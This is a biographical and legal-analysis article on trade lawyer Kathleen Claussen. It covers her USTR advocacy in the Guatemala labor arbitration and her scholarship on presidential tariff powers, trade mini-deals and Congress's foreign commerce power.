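# Kathleen Claussen: trade lawyer, US trade official and Georgetown law professor

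## Education, The Hague and the US trade office, to 2017

Kathleen Claussen is an American trade lawyer and a professor at Georgetown University's law school in Washington. She mainly studies who may restrict trade in the name of security and under what law, a question at the center of the US tariff cases of 2025 and 2026. According to Georgetown Law, she has testified on US tariff law and executive power before the US Congress, the British House of Lords and the European Parliament. She came to the subject through legal practice, first at an arbitration body in The Hague and then as a lawyer for the US government.

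### Who holds the trade power

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to set duties on imports and to regulate trade with other nations (the foreign commerce power). The president can negotiate with other governments, but that role alone does not let a president change a tariff rate.

In practice Congress delegates much of its power over tariffs by passing statutes that let the president or an agency use it, usually with conditions. One statute may let the president lower duties in return for another country's cuts. Another may let the president raise them once an agency has found that imports threaten national security. Most legal fights over US tariffs are therefore about what a particular statute allows.

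The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), an agency in the Executive Office of the President, does much of the daily work, negotiating trade agreements and arguing US trade disputes. Congress keeps some control over it. When USTR litigates at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the U.S. Code requires it to consult private-sector advisory committees and consider the views of interested businesses and non-governmental groups. It must also publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, that lists the parties, the main issues and the measures in dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* explains that after a US defeat at the WTO, federal law stays the same until Congress or the executive removes the offending measure.

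### How a dispute goes to arbitration

Arbitration between governments requires their consent, which they usually give in advance in a treaty clause. The clause sets out which complaints may go to arbitration and how the two sides will choose the arbitrators who will decide them. The arbitrators form a tribunal, often called a panel in trade agreements, for that one case. They take written arguments from each side, normally hold a hearing, and issue a decision.

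One arbitration between states concerned the Kishenganga River, a tributary of the Indus. India planned a 330-megawatt hydroelectric plant there, and Pakistan alleged that it would divert the river and make Pakistan's own planned project unworkable. The two countries had signed a treaty on the Indus waters in 1960, but nobody had ever set up a tribunal under it. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *State to State Arbitration at the Permanent Court of Arbitration* (2012) describes the seven-member tribunal formed for this dispute, chaired by the American judge Stephen Schwebel, whom the UN Secretary-General appointed as the treaty provided.

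Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign company or individual bring a claim under an investment treaty directly against a government, without waiting for their own government to take up the complaint. In *Bilcon v. Canada*, a group of investors brought such a claim under the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The tribunal first ruled that Canada had breached the agreement, then decided damages in a separate phase. The investors asked for about US$443 million, and the tribunal awarded them US$7 million plus interest, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*. Each side asked a Canadian court to set aside the ruling it disliked. The courts dismissed both applications, and the investors appealed.

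### Indiana, Belfast and Yale

Claussen earned her first degree at Indiana University, where she held a Wells Scholarship, a merit award. She then went to Queen's University Belfast on a Mitchell Scholarship, which funds Americans' graduate study on the island of Ireland. The US-Ireland Alliance's *Kathleen Claussen* lists her as a 2007 Mitchell Scholar with a master's degree in international politics. She focused on resolving ethnic conflict, studied the conflicts in Kosovo, Moldova and Georgia, and volunteered with local efforts to heal divisions in Northern Ireland.

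Claussen then went to Yale Law School, where students run the law journals, choosing and editing articles by professors and practicing lawyers. She shared the top editor's post at the *Yale Journal of International Law* and sat on the boards of the *Yale Law Journal* and the *Yale Law and Policy Review*. According to Georgetown Law, while at Yale she also received the Howard M. Holtzmann Fellowship, for the study of international dispute settlement, and a prize for excellence in international law from the Jerome Sayles Hess Fund.

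She clerked for Judge David F. Hamilton of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A law clerk researches the cases before a judge and helps draft opinions.

### The Permanent Court of Arbitration

Claussen next moved into international arbitration, as legal counsel at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Despite its name, the institution, which grew out of the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, has a permanent office that serves tribunals but no standing bench of judges. Each member state may put up to four people on a list of possible arbitrators, but the parties to a case may choose arbitrators who aren't on it.

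That office, the International Bureau, acts as a registry. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Annual Report 2013*, the staff carry official communications between arbitrators and parties, keep the documents safe, handle the money, and arrange hearings, translation and interpretation. Lawyers in such a post serve the tribunal and take neither side. Claussen advised on disputes between countries, and on investment and commercial arbitrations involving countries or international organizations.

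The annual report lists her among ten legal counsel in The Hague. It gives dates for people who arrived or left during 2013 but none for her, so she evidently worked there for the whole year. The office administered 104 cases that year, 35 of them new. Of the 104, 62 arose under investment treaties or investment laws, 30 arose under contracts between private parties and states or other public bodies, and eight were between states.

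Kishenganga was among those eight, and its tribunal issued a partial award in February 2013 and a final one in December. The office also served as registry for *Bilcon*, whose hearing on jurisdiction and liability opened in October 2013 with a live stream, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *News & Cases*. Claussen's public biographies do not name the cases she handled, so these two show the kind of work the office did, but she may not have worked on either.

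### The trade office

Claussen worked at USTR from 2014 to 2017, according to the US-Ireland Alliance. She was now working for a party to disputes. Georgetown Law gives her title as Associate General Counsel, but official papers from 2015 list her as Assistant General Counsel, so she may have been promoted while she was there.

She represented the United States in litigation at the WTO and before tribunals set up under US trade agreements, according to the University of Miami's *International Law and Trade Expert Professor Kathleen Claussen* (2018). She was also a legal adviser in trade negotiations.

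Her third assignment was further from ordinary trade law. She worked on economic security for USTR at the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, an FBI-led group in which federal agencies pool their work on cyber threats. "Economic security" is the justification that a trade measure protects the nation's security or economic strength. Her biographies don't detail her work there, but the posting placed her among investigators and security officials several years before she published her main articles on trade and security.

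### The labor case against Guatemala

The fullest public record of Claussen's work as an advocate comes from a dispute over workers' rights. In 2011, the United States accused Guatemala of breaking the labor chapter of CAFTA-DR, a US trade agreement with the Dominican Republic and five Central American countries. It was the first labor case the United States had taken to dispute settlement under a trade agreement, according to the International Labor Rights Forum, an advocacy group.

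The procedure was fast on paper. According to *United States Initiates CAFTA-DR Labor Law Arbitration Against Guatemala* (2011), the two governments had 15 days to agree on a chair from a pool of arbitrators and 15 more to choose the other panel members. The panel then had 120 days to produce an initial report, unless the governments agreed otherwise.

They agreed otherwise many times. The United States asked for a panel on August 9, 2011, but the third seat was not filled until November 30, 2012. The governments suspended the case that same day and then negotiated a plan to improve enforcement in Guatemala. The United States decided that the plan had failed and restarted the case in September 2014. The following January, USTR's *CAFTA–DR Dispute Settlement Proceeding* (2015) invited public comment and listed Claussen as the contact.

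The hearing took place in Guatemala City on June 2, 2015. USTR's general counsel, Timothy Reif, opened for the United States, and two of his lawyers presented the rest. USTR's *Oral Statement by the United States* (2015) shows that Justin Miller covered the employers who had defied court orders to reinstate dismissed workers. Claussen argued the meaning of the treaty, then the claims about labor inspections and union registration.

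The treaty clause at issue, Article 16.2.1(a), set four conditions for a breach: the laws had to be labor laws, the government had to have failed to "effectively enforce" them, the failure had to result from a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction", and it had to occur "in a manner affecting trade" between the parties.

The governments disagreed about nearly every phrase. By Claussen's account, Guatemala held that enforcement meant taking action, and only by some parts of the state. She argued that effective enforcement meant compelling compliance with the law, and that judges and prosecutors shared this duty as much as inspectors did. Guatemala also said that a "course" of inaction implied a deliberate policy. Claussen answered that the treaty contained no words to that effect, and that repeated failure was enough, though an isolated failure was not.

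The trade condition mattered most in the end. Claussen argued that an employer who fires union organizers and never has to reinstate them saves the back pay, the fine and the expense of bargaining with a union. Competitors who obey the law bear those costs, so the government's inaction has changed the terms of competition. She argued that the United States therefore did not have to show lost sales or lower prices, or compare each company's position before and after. She said that requiring this would put an impossible burden on any government that complained.

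She then turned to the inspectors. In 2011, workers from four palm plantations waited two months for an attempted inspection, which came only after they agreed to give the inspectors money for gasoline. Guatemala disputed the gasoline claim. It also said that inspectors had checked 52 of the 70 coffee farms covered by a 2008 group complaint, but one of the two reports it offered as proof recorded a look at the books in a government office. The law allowed ten days to register a union, but Guatemala's own public figures for 2011 and 2012 showed an average of seven months.

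The United States lost the case. The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel's *Final Report of the Panel* came out on June 14, 2017, almost six years after the request, and decided the three groups of claims on different grounds.

Miller's group came closest. The panel found that Guatemala had failed to make employers comply with court orders at eight worksites, involving 74 workers. But it held that the United States had not proved that these failures amounted to a course of inaction affecting trade.

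The panel found enough evidence for only one of the failures alleged in Claussen's inspection claims. Fribo, a clothing maker, had obstructed inspectors in September 2007 and received no penalty. The panel reasoned that if the ministry had acted, Guatemala could easily have produced the papers, but it produced none. Claussen had urged similar reasoning on a related point at the hearing. The panel gave little weight to a statement from union members at another clothing factory, Koa Modas, because it lacked detail and corroboration. A single proven failure did not amount to a "course" of conduct.

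Some of the difficulty came from how the United States had protected its witnesses. It had blacked out parts of its exhibits and asked the head of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, the World Bank's arbitration body, to confirm that the redacted copies matched the originals. Guatemala objected that it could not answer evidence it could not fully see. A majority of the CAFTA-DR arbitral panel held that it had no authority to order full copies, but reserved the right to give less weight to evidence the redactions had weakened. Fribo was an easier case because everyone knew which company and dates were at issue. The coffee-farm allegations concerned unnamed workplaces, and the panel observed that a government might be unable to find evidence against such general claims.

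The panel rejected the union-registration claims without reaching their merits. In October 2014 Guatemala had complained that the original US request was too vague, and had asked for a separate first stage to settle the point. The panel refused the separate stage, but ruled in its final report that it had no jurisdiction over the union-registration claims because the request didn't include them. The request dated from 2011, so the omission predated Claussen's time at the agency.

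The outcome set a demanding standard for enforcing labor rights through a trade agreement. The panel accepted that dozens of workers had not received remedies that Guatemala's courts had ordered, but found no breach of the treaty. Claussen left government that year for the law faculty of the University of Miami, where she began writing about how agencies such as USTR administer trade law day to day.

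## University of Miami, from 2017: how US trade law works in practice

Claussen joined the University of Miami as tariffs were returning to the center of US politics. In March 2018 President Donald Trump put tariffs of 25 percent on imported steel and 10 percent on imported aluminum, after the Commerce Department concluded that the imports threatened national security. He relied on a 1962 law that had not been used since an investigation in 2001. Claussen thought that the many trade scholars who saw the tariffs as a raw use of power against the rules of the trading system had overlooked some of the rules.

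### Powers to lower tariffs and powers to raise them

In *Trade's Security Exceptionalism*, Claussen (2020) divided the trade powers Congress has delegated to the president into two groups, those for lowering trade barriers by negotiating with other countries and those for raising barriers when economic security requires it. Scholars had studied the first group closely but mostly ignored the second, which she calls the "three-digit" laws because trade lawyers know them by section number.

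She divided the second group into "hard" and "soft" security exceptions. Hard exceptions mention national security or a national emergency in their text. Soft ones respond to unfair treatment of American commerce, which she also counts as a matter of economic security. The distinction is loose, since she classifies Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974 as hard even though a president can use it when a surge of imports seriously injures a US industry, and national security is only one of the factors to weigh in choosing a remedy.

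### The five main tariff statutes

**Section 232** of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 is the hard exception behind the steel tariffs. Any company or public body can ask the Commerce Department to investigate a product, or the department can start an investigation itself. It has 270 days to report whether imports "threaten to impair the national security". If it finds a threat, the president decides on the response, and the statute sets no maximum rate and no end date. The statute also requires officials to recognize the close link between the nation's economic welfare and its security, which makes a threat easier to find. Presidents acted only five times on the 26 investigations up to 2001, always over oil. *Beware the "Securitization" of Trade Policy* (2025) counted fourteen Section 232 cases under way by October 2025 and questioned whether upholstered wooden products could threaten national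 security.

**IEEPA**, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, requires no investigation. The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to US security, foreign policy or the economy, and may then regulate or prohibit imports of foreign property, among many other transactions. The act does not mention tariffs, so it sets no limit on their rate. The president must consult Congress and send it reports. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

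The act grew out of a 10 percent tariff on imports that President Richard Nixon imposed in 1971 under a First World War statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress later confined that statute to wartime and passed IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. Presidents used IEEPA mainly for sanctions. In 2019 Trump threatened to use it for tariffs on Mexico, citing immigration, but he had not imposed them when Claussen's article came out. A central question in the 2025 litigation was whether a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them.

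**Section 301** of the Trade Act of 1974 lets USTR impose duties, withdraw trade concessions or negotiate a settlement if it finds that a foreign government's practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens US commerce. The statute doesn't cap duty rates, but the measures end after four years unless an industry that benefits asks to keep them. Businesses started most of the early cases. Claussen reports that USTR restricted trade in only sixteen of more than a hundred cases before 2018. That year USTR found that China's practices on technology transfer and intellectual property met the test, and the resulting tariffs covered far more goods than any earlier use of the law.

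**Section 338** of the Tariff Act of 1930 applies when a country discriminates against US commerce compared with that of other countries. The president can impose duties of up to 50 percent, with no expiry date, and can ban the country's goods if the discrimination continues. The International Trade Commission (ITC), an independent federal agency, gathers information for the president, but the statute is unclear about whether the president needs the ITC's findings before acting. Officials often threatened to use Section 338 in the mid-twentieth century, but by 2020 even trade specialists rarely discussed it.

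**Section 122** of the Trade Act of 1974 has the tightest limits. It covers serious problems in international payments, such as a large balance-of-payments deficit or an imminent fall in the dollar. The president can act without an agency investigation, but the extra duty cannot exceed 15 percent and ends after 150 days unless Congress extends it by law. In 2020 the provision was so obscure that Claussen mentioned it only in a footnote, among the specialized soft exceptions.

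### How Congress lost its check

Claussen's main complaint is that Congress supervises the two groups of powers so differently. When a president negotiates a major free trade agreement, Congress usually sets the terms through a procedure called "fast track". The president must consult lawmakers during the talks and then submit the agreement to Congress, which votes on it without amendments. Lawmakers have added conditions to this process since the 1970s, but a president who raises tariffs for security reasons faces far fewer.

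This was partly an accident. Several trade statutes once let one or both houses of Congress cancel an executive action without the president's signature, a power called a legislative veto. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*, which removed this check on the president's tariff powers but left the powers in place. To stop a tariff, Congress now has to pass a law, and if the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each house must vote to override.

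A federal appeals court had upheld Nixon's tariff in 1975, and a year later the Supreme Court upheld fees on imported oil under Section 232. When Claussen wrote, the steel tariffs were facing a new challenge under the nondelegation doctrine, the principle that Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power without guidance. She doubted that the Supreme Court would want to police a power tied to security.

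Claussen's most surprising claim in the article is that these exceptions were not meant to promote protectionism, and that several began as ways of supporting freer trade. In the early 1920s the US Tariff Commission, a forerunner of the ITC, wanted powers to make other countries stop discriminating against American goods. Its campaign led to the language of Section 338. Supporters of Section 301 likewise hoped that the threat of tariffs would open foreign markets.

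Free trade policy began as an emergency measure. Because of the Depression, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress in 1934 for power to negotiate lower tariffs. Congress granted it for three years, then kept renewing it until lowering tariffs became normal policy.

Her evidence is weaker for Section 232, which soon looked like protection, even if its purpose was defense. The first version, in 1954, only barred the president from lowering a tariff if the cut would threaten production needed for defense. But the 1955 version let the president restrict imports, and the House committee behind it complained that imports had damaged the country's capacity to produce coal, oil and several metals.

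Claussen used this history to answer Trump's critics without defending his policy. She wrote that his tariffs were "not lawless", since they rested on statutes that Congress had left in force, and that earlier presidents had used the same powers. The real change was in scale, as tariffs were now so extensive that raising them looked like the normal policy.

She also took the case for the exceptions seriously. A president can act faster than Congress and may know of threats that lawmakers don't. Tariffs can give a negotiator leverage or serve as an alternative to military force. In one theory, a president, elected by the whole country, is less likely than members of Congress to protect a local industry, although Claussen cites scholars who reject this.

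She concluded that the risks were greater. A president who disagrees with Congress about free trade can make the exception the rule, and Congress will struggle to take the power back. The investigations may also be a weak safeguard. A former Commerce Department official who had worked on a Section 232 case from 1983 said that each investigation rested on a scenario, "and depending on the scenario, you can predict the result."

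### What she proposed

In February 2020 Claussen presented the argument at a symposium at Duke University's law school. Trujillo (2020), in *An Introduction to Trade and National Security*, wrote that she offered ways to "de-exceptionalize" trade and security, meaning to stop the law from treating them as opposites. Claussen was more pessimistic in the published article, where she wrote that Congress was unlikely to repeal the exceptions because a president would probably veto the bill and some of the statutes support programs that lawmakers want to keep, such as sanctions.

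She therefore proposed procedural changes. Congress could make presidents consult it before and after imposing a tariff, and could set a date on which the tariff would end. It could let only industries, not politically led agencies, start investigations. It could also give the ITC the final decision in some cases, or require USTR and the Commerce Department to work together so that someone considers the combined effect of their tariffs. She also suggested a committee of officials and business representatives that would report to Congress, and wanted a larger role for the courts.

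Claussen acknowledged that the fast-track model could lead to paralysis, and that an overactive Congress could block tariffs the country needed. She didn't choose among the options or draft a statute. But she thought most of the bills then before Congress were too weak, because they mainly defined "national security" more precisely or moved powers from one politically controlled agency to another.

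### The agencies behind the president

In her next major article, *Trade Administration*, Claussen (2021) argued that executive agencies now make most trade law. Lawyers had been debating whether Congress or the president should control trade. These agencies, which she called the "trade administrative state", write rules, check whether others follow them, settle disputes and enforce the results. In the tariff fights of Trump's first term, they carried out the investigations, applied the duties and decided which products to exempt.

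USTR supervises much of this work, and Claussen compares the agency to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews other agencies' regulations. Much of the trade agencies' work is not subject to the usual requirements of US administrative law, under which an agency must generally publish a proposed rule, take public comments and be ready to defend the result in court. When Congress requires procedures at all, it often lets the trade agencies design their own.

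Claussen also found that USTR steps in when another agency proposes a domestic rule that would break international trade law. The concentration of power that excludes the public can therefore also help the United States keep its promises to other countries. Claussen wanted to preserve that benefit while adding more judicial review and requiring agencies to justify their decisions.

The article draws on the history of the trade statutes and on conversations with former government colleagues about how the system works in practice. Claussen's years at USTR gave her access to knowledge few academics have, though outsiders can't easily check accounts of unwritten procedures.

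### Counting the mini-deals

*Trade's Mini-Deals* (Claussen, 2022) is about narrow trade agreements that the executive concludes without a vote of Congress on the finished text. Claussen preferred the term "trade executive agreement" to the nickname "mini-deal" because some of the deals are substantial. The 2019 agreement with Japan, for example, cut tariffs on 241 categories of products and came with 78 pages of rules, seven exchanges of letters and a separate agreement on digital trade.

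No complete list of these agreements existed. Through most of 2019 and 2020, she and a team of librarians and students searched US and foreign government websites, congressional and executive records, industry sites and journal articles, and she asked former colleagues in government. They identified 1,225 agreements with 130 countries and obtained the full text of 1,012. By comparison, the United States had made 15 free trade agreements through fast track. In 2020 alone, 32 mini-deals took effect.

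The agreements do several kinds of work:

- Some set rules for private businesses. One with Mexico covers how growers must treat tomatoes before exporting them to the United States.
- Others bind the US government directly. An agreement on beef gives Japanese officials access to American meat plants.
- A few commit the United States to start making a rule. In 2020 it promised Bolivia that it would propose recognizing singani, a Bolivian spirit, as a distinctive type of brandy.
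- The rest mostly set up cooperation or talks, including at least 54 framework agreements on trade and investment.

The total includes agreements that Congress clearly authorized in advance as well as those with doubtful authority, and it counts a short exchange of letters the same as a major deal. It shows how common the practice is, but not how much trade the deals affect or how many exceed the executive's powers.

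Claussen traces the growth of mini-deals to the Trade Act of 1974. The act made free trade agreements harder to conclude, which gave negotiators a reason to look for another route. It also put USTR in charge of coordinating trade policy. The State Department requires a detailed internal memorandum for most other executive agreements and confirms that there is legal authority, but USTR makes that judgment itself for mini-deals. USTR shares its plans with a committee of more than a dozen agencies and can sign once the committee agrees to the final text.

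Executive officials told Claussen that the power to make such deals is implicit in their agencies' mandates. One at USTR described a recent agreement with Brazil as an ordinary tool. Claussen argues that an agency needs Congress's permission to make a trade deal because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. None of the agreements she collected states the authority behind it. She also cites *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.*, a 1953 appeals court decision which held that a president could not make a trade agreement on inherent authority alone. She later developed this at Georgetown into a broader constitutional argument against presidential control of trade.

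Yet she did not want to abolish mini-deals. They solve practical problems, often for a particular American industry, that would hardly justify years of negotiation and a vote in Congress. She objected to the process, above all its secrecy. In a companion essay, *Trade Transparency*, Claussen (2022) wrote that often only the negotiators know what a deal contains. She blamed this on a lack of rules for publishing the texts and reporting them to Congress. This complaint is stronger than the one about legal authority, because an importer may have to follow a rule it cannot find, and Congress cannot judge whether a deal exceeds the powers it granted without seeing the text.

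Some lawmakers objected in 2020 when the Trump administration concluded a deal with Ecuador without consulting them, while others encouraged further small deals. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* has since described a "proliferation" of executive-led trade initiatives that Congress has no formal role in approving. The European Union makes mini-deals too. *The Art of the Mini-Deals*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, reports that a search of the EU's official journal for trade instruments returned more than 2,000 entries, many of them mini-deals.

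Claussen's research also reached the people who negotiate such agreements. In 2024 she hosted more than two dozen officials, scholars and practicing lawyers at a meeting in London, and the materials she prepared for the officials included her article, according to Georgetown Law's *Workshop Takes Stock of New Modalities of International Economic Deals* (2024).

### Public service and a new kind of labor case

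At Miami she also taught cyber law, a subject related to her earlier task-force posting, and worked on a federal study of how agencies resolve disputes. Her article on investment disputes, *The International Claims Trade*, won the Smit-Lowenfeld Prize in International Arbitration. In 2020 and 2021 she served on the Biden-Harris transition team. She covered the trade, commerce and development agencies, according to Georgetown Law.

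She later returned to the problem she had argued over in Guatemala City. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, created a "rapid response" mechanism for labor complaints. Claussen and the economist Chad Bown examined it in *Corporate Accountability by Treaty* (2024), published in the *American Journal of International Law*.

The mechanism deals with one workplace at a time. If the United States believes that a Mexican factory is denying workers the right to organize or bargain collectively, it can ask Mexico to review the case. Mexico has ten days to say whether it will and 45 days to complete the review. Meanwhile, US customs can delay final settlement of duties on the factory's goods. If the governments still disagree, a panel can examine the case and ask to visit the factory. A factory found to have denied these rights can lose the agreement's lower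 tariffs, and repeat offenders can lose access to the US market.

A case under the new mechanism can concern a single factory, whereas the treaty clause in the Guatemala case required proof of a pattern of government failure. The factory must make goods or supply services that are traded between the two countries or compete with the other country's. The mechanism also puts financial pressure on the company responsible. But it is lopsided, because Mexico can use it against an American workplace only if that workplace is already under an enforced order of the US labor board.

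Claussen is on the rosters from which governments choose panelists for USMCA disputes, so she could be asked to judge the kind of case she once argued.

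## Georgetown: who may regulate foreign commerce

Claussen joined Georgetown's law faculty in January 2023, as Georgetown Law (2022) had announced the previous summer. She had just held visiting posts at Washington and Lee and at Northwestern. She was already a non-resident fellow of Georgetown's Institute of International Economic Law and a co-editor of the *Journal of International Economic Law*. John H. Jackson, a leading trade scholar at Georgetown, had founded both.

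At Miami she had mostly studied how presidents and agencies use the trade powers that Congress gave them. She now wrote two long articles with Timothy Meyer, a law professor at Duke, on whether the president has any trade powers beyond those Congress has granted. Meyer had represented the plaintiffs in the first major challenge to the 2018 steel tariffs, as the earlier article discloses.

### How a trade statute grows in court

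In 2024 Claussen and Meyer, in *Economic Security and the Separation of Powers*, described how presidents of both parties had stretched their trade powers. The process has four steps:

1. Congress passes a broad trade statute that mentions security. Section 232, the law behind the steel tariffs, also lets officials consider unemployment, falling government revenue and lost investment.
2. An administration presents a commercial problem as one of economic security. Officials under both Trump and Biden did this to defend tariffs and trade agreements.
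3. Someone sues, and government lawyers reply that the statute is not the president's only source of power. They say it adds to an authority over foreign affairs that the president already has under the Constitution.
4. The court reads the statute generously, much as it might in a case about war or diplomacy, and the limits that Congress wrote into it lose some of their force.

The third step borrows from the law of war powers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's permission, because he then has Congress's powers as well as his own. This reasoning makes sense for military action, since the Constitution divides military powers between the president and Congress.

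Claussen and Meyer argue that it makes no sense for tariffs, because the president has no constitutional power of his own to add to Congress's. When the framers wrote the Constitution, there was no income tax and import duties supplied most federal revenue, so setting them was part of Congress's power to tax. If Congress asks the president in a statute to judge whether imports threaten security, it is using his expertise, not calling on a separate constitutional power.

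Their main example is *Transpacific Steel v. United States*. Section 232 gives the president 90 days after a Commerce Department report to decide what to do, and 15 more to do it. Trump met those deadlines for the steel tariffs he proclaimed in March 2018. In August, months after the deadlines had passed, he imposed a further tariff on steel from Turkey alone. Importers sued, and three judges of the Court of International Trade, the federal trial court for tariff cases, unanimously ruled the increase unlawful. They stressed that Congress had added the deadlines in 1988 because presidents kept revising old measures without justifying them again.

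On appeal, the government argued that the president's power to keep acting was at its strongest in foreign policy and national security. In 2021 the Federal Circuit, which reviews the trade court's decisions, upheld the increase by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that a president who missed the deadline broke one instruction but kept the power to act. It also held that the "action" in the statute could be a continuing plan that the president could adjust later. Judge Jimmie Reyna dissented, fearing that the decision in effect moved the tariff power from Congress to the president. Four of the six judges who heard the case in the two courts thought the increase unlawful.

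The majority never expressly adopted the constitutional argument. *Trade, Economic Security, and Presidential Power*, a December 2025 summary in The Regulatory Review, overstates the ruling by reporting that the court agreed with the claim of inherent authority. Claussen and Meyer write only that the court "might as well have" embraced it. They infer this from the result, which another reader could see as resting on a generous but ordinary reading of the word "action".

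The same court had come closer to an open endorsement in 2020, in Meyer's own case, *American Institute for International Steel v. United States*. It rejected his clients' challenge because of a 1976 Supreme Court precedent, but added that a future case might have to consider the president's "independent constitutional authority" over national security and dealings with other nations. The remark did not decide the case, so it does not bind later courts.

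The government also lost on this ground in 2022, when the Court of International Trade rejected its argument that tariffs on Chinese goods fell under a foreign-affairs exception to the Administrative Procedure Act. That law generally makes agencies take public comments and explain their rules.

Presidents make similar claims outside court. In 2023 Congress approved a trade agreement with Taiwan and required USTR to show lawmakers its proposals in any further talks. Biden signed the bill but said he would disregard such requirements where they intruded on his power to negotiate.

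### Three changes to the law

Claussen and Meyer didn't expect the courts to correct themselves, so they addressed their proposals to Congress.

They would first put a time limit on tariffs. The president would notify Congress when imposing one, and it would end after a fixed period, such as 90 or 180 days, unless Congress voted to keep it. The president could not renew it alone. The limit would apply to tariffs under Section 232, IEEPA and the part of Section 301 that gives USTR discretion. It would not apply to ordinary duties on subsidized or unfairly cheap imports, which already have detailed procedures and court review. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, had introduced a similarly structured bill in 2017.

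The time limit is meant to require a tariff's supporters to win a majority of each house to keep it, rather than requiring its opponents to override a veto to end it. The article recommends a fast-track procedure for extending tariffs. Without one, a minority of senators could end a tariff that most of Congress wanted, since most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate.

Trump signed the proclamation imposing the 2018 steel tariffs on March 8. A 90-day limit counted from that date would have ended them on June 6, and a 180-day limit on September 4. In August, Trump increased the tariff on Turkish steel. With a 90-day limit, there would have been no general steel tariff left to increase unless Congress had voted to extend it. With a 180-day limit, he could still have made the increase, but the original tariff would have had only a few weeks left.

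The steel tariffs outlasted Trump's first term without Congress having to vote on them. Nobody can know how Congress would have voted in 2018, when the president's party controlled both houses. The time limit would also have made the tariffs less useful to the steelmakers they were meant to help, because a company is unlikely to reopen a mill for a tariff that may end in six months.

The next proposal would bar the executive from using an international agreement as the legal basis for importing, exporting or regulating any good or service unless Congress had explicitly authorized the agreement in advance or approved it afterward. Presidents could still negotiate and sign any agreement, and the rule would not cover nonbinding statements. It would also stop the executive from using one approved agreement to justify unapproved ones. Claussen and Meyer concede that such a strict rule would restrict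 some harmless deals and miss some troubling ones. They prefer it because the executive tends to read vague limits as narrowly as it can.

This goes further than Claussen's earlier work on mini-deals, where she objected mainly to secrecy. It would not necessarily end mini-deals, since Congress could authorize whole classes of them in advance.

Their last proposal would end the Federal Circuit's exclusive right to hear most trade appeals. That court spends most of its time on patents, more than 80 percent in 2018 by one of its judges' estimates. Because no other appeals court hears these cases, appeals courts rarely disagree about trade law, and such disagreements are a main reason the Supreme Court takes cases. Claussen and Meyer also found that one judge, Richard Taranto, had written the opinions in four important Section 232 cases. They would send appeals to the D.C. Circuit, which specializes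 in disputes with federal agencies, or let some go straight from the trade court to the Supreme Court.

The evidence for this change is weaker than for the other two. It shows that trade is a small part of the Federal Circuit's work, but not that the D.C. Circuit would have decided the steel cases differently. The Federal Circuit also ruled against Trump's IEEPA tariffs in 2025, so it does not always defer to the president.

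The 2024 article is more hopeful about avoiding a presidential veto than Claussen was in 2020. It suggests putting the limits into a large trade bill that also gives the president something, such as new authority to negotiate agreements.

### Evidence from the founding

The proposed limits might not hold if the Constitution itself gives the president some power over trade, because a statute can take back only power that Congress granted. Claussen and Meyer took up this problem in *The Foreign Commerce Power*, published in the *California Law Review* in 2026.

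They concentrated on the eighteenth century partly because the present Supreme Court gives great weight to how the founding generation understood the Constitution and often discounts later practices.

Some defenders of presidential power argue that the Constitution gave the president the British monarch's remaining foreign-affairs powers. Claussen and Meyer accept this theory for the sake of argument, then ask what power over trade the monarch had. Parliament had long controlled taxes, including import duties. In 1625 the House of Commons granted Charles I the customary duties for one year instead of for life. He kept collecting them without permission, and Parliament outlawed this in 1641.

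A better test came in 1713, when Britain and France ended a war with a peace treaty and a companion treaty on commerce. The crown could make peace on its own, but it needed Parliament to lower the duties on French goods. The government wanted the trade terms to encourage peace and to gain an advantage over the Dutch. British wool and wine interests feared French competition, and the Commons rejected the bill. Parliament kept its control over trade even when trade was part of a peace settlement.

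The American states began with the opposite problem, a national government too weak to regulate trade. In 1783 Britain shut American ships out of the British West Indies. Virginia's legislature voted to let Congress retaliate, but the plan needed the other states' support and failed. Delegates came to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 largely agreeing that Congress should have the power to regulate trade, but they argued about how Congress should use it. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina wanted trade laws to require a two-thirds vote, but he lost.

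Claussen and Meyer found no sign in the Convention's records that anyone considered giving this power to the president. This is an argument from silence, and they acknowledge that the delegates said little directly about how to divide trade power between the president and Congress. Pinckney's proposal strengthens the argument, because delegates who feared that a bare majority of Congress would neglect their region's interests would hardly have trusted one person with the decision.

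A 1794 law provides more direct evidence. Congress let President George Washington impose an embargo if public safety required it, but only while Congress was out of session, and any embargo would expire 15 days after lawmakers returned. The time limit on tariffs that Claussen and Meyer had proposed two years earlier follows much the same principle.

A few years later, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. The navy secretary ordered captains to seize ships coming from those ports as well. Captain George Little obeyed and seized a Danish vessel, the *Flying Fish*, sailing from a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held him personally liable because a military order could not override the rule Congress had set. In July 1813, during the war with Britain, President James Madison asked Congress for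 an embargo on British goods. Congress did not pass one until December.

Some of the historical record gives Claussen and Meyer less support. When Washington declared the country neutral in Europe's wars in 1793, Alexander Hamilton and Madison argued at length in print over whether he had the power to do so. Neither discussed Congress's power over foreign commerce, although the proclamation plainly affected trade. Claussen and Meyer answer that the proclamation announced a policy and bound nobody outside the executive branch. Presidents also had a substantial role in trade policy through treaties, which needed the Senate's consent. The House of Representatives twice claimed a say over commercial treaties but backed down both times.

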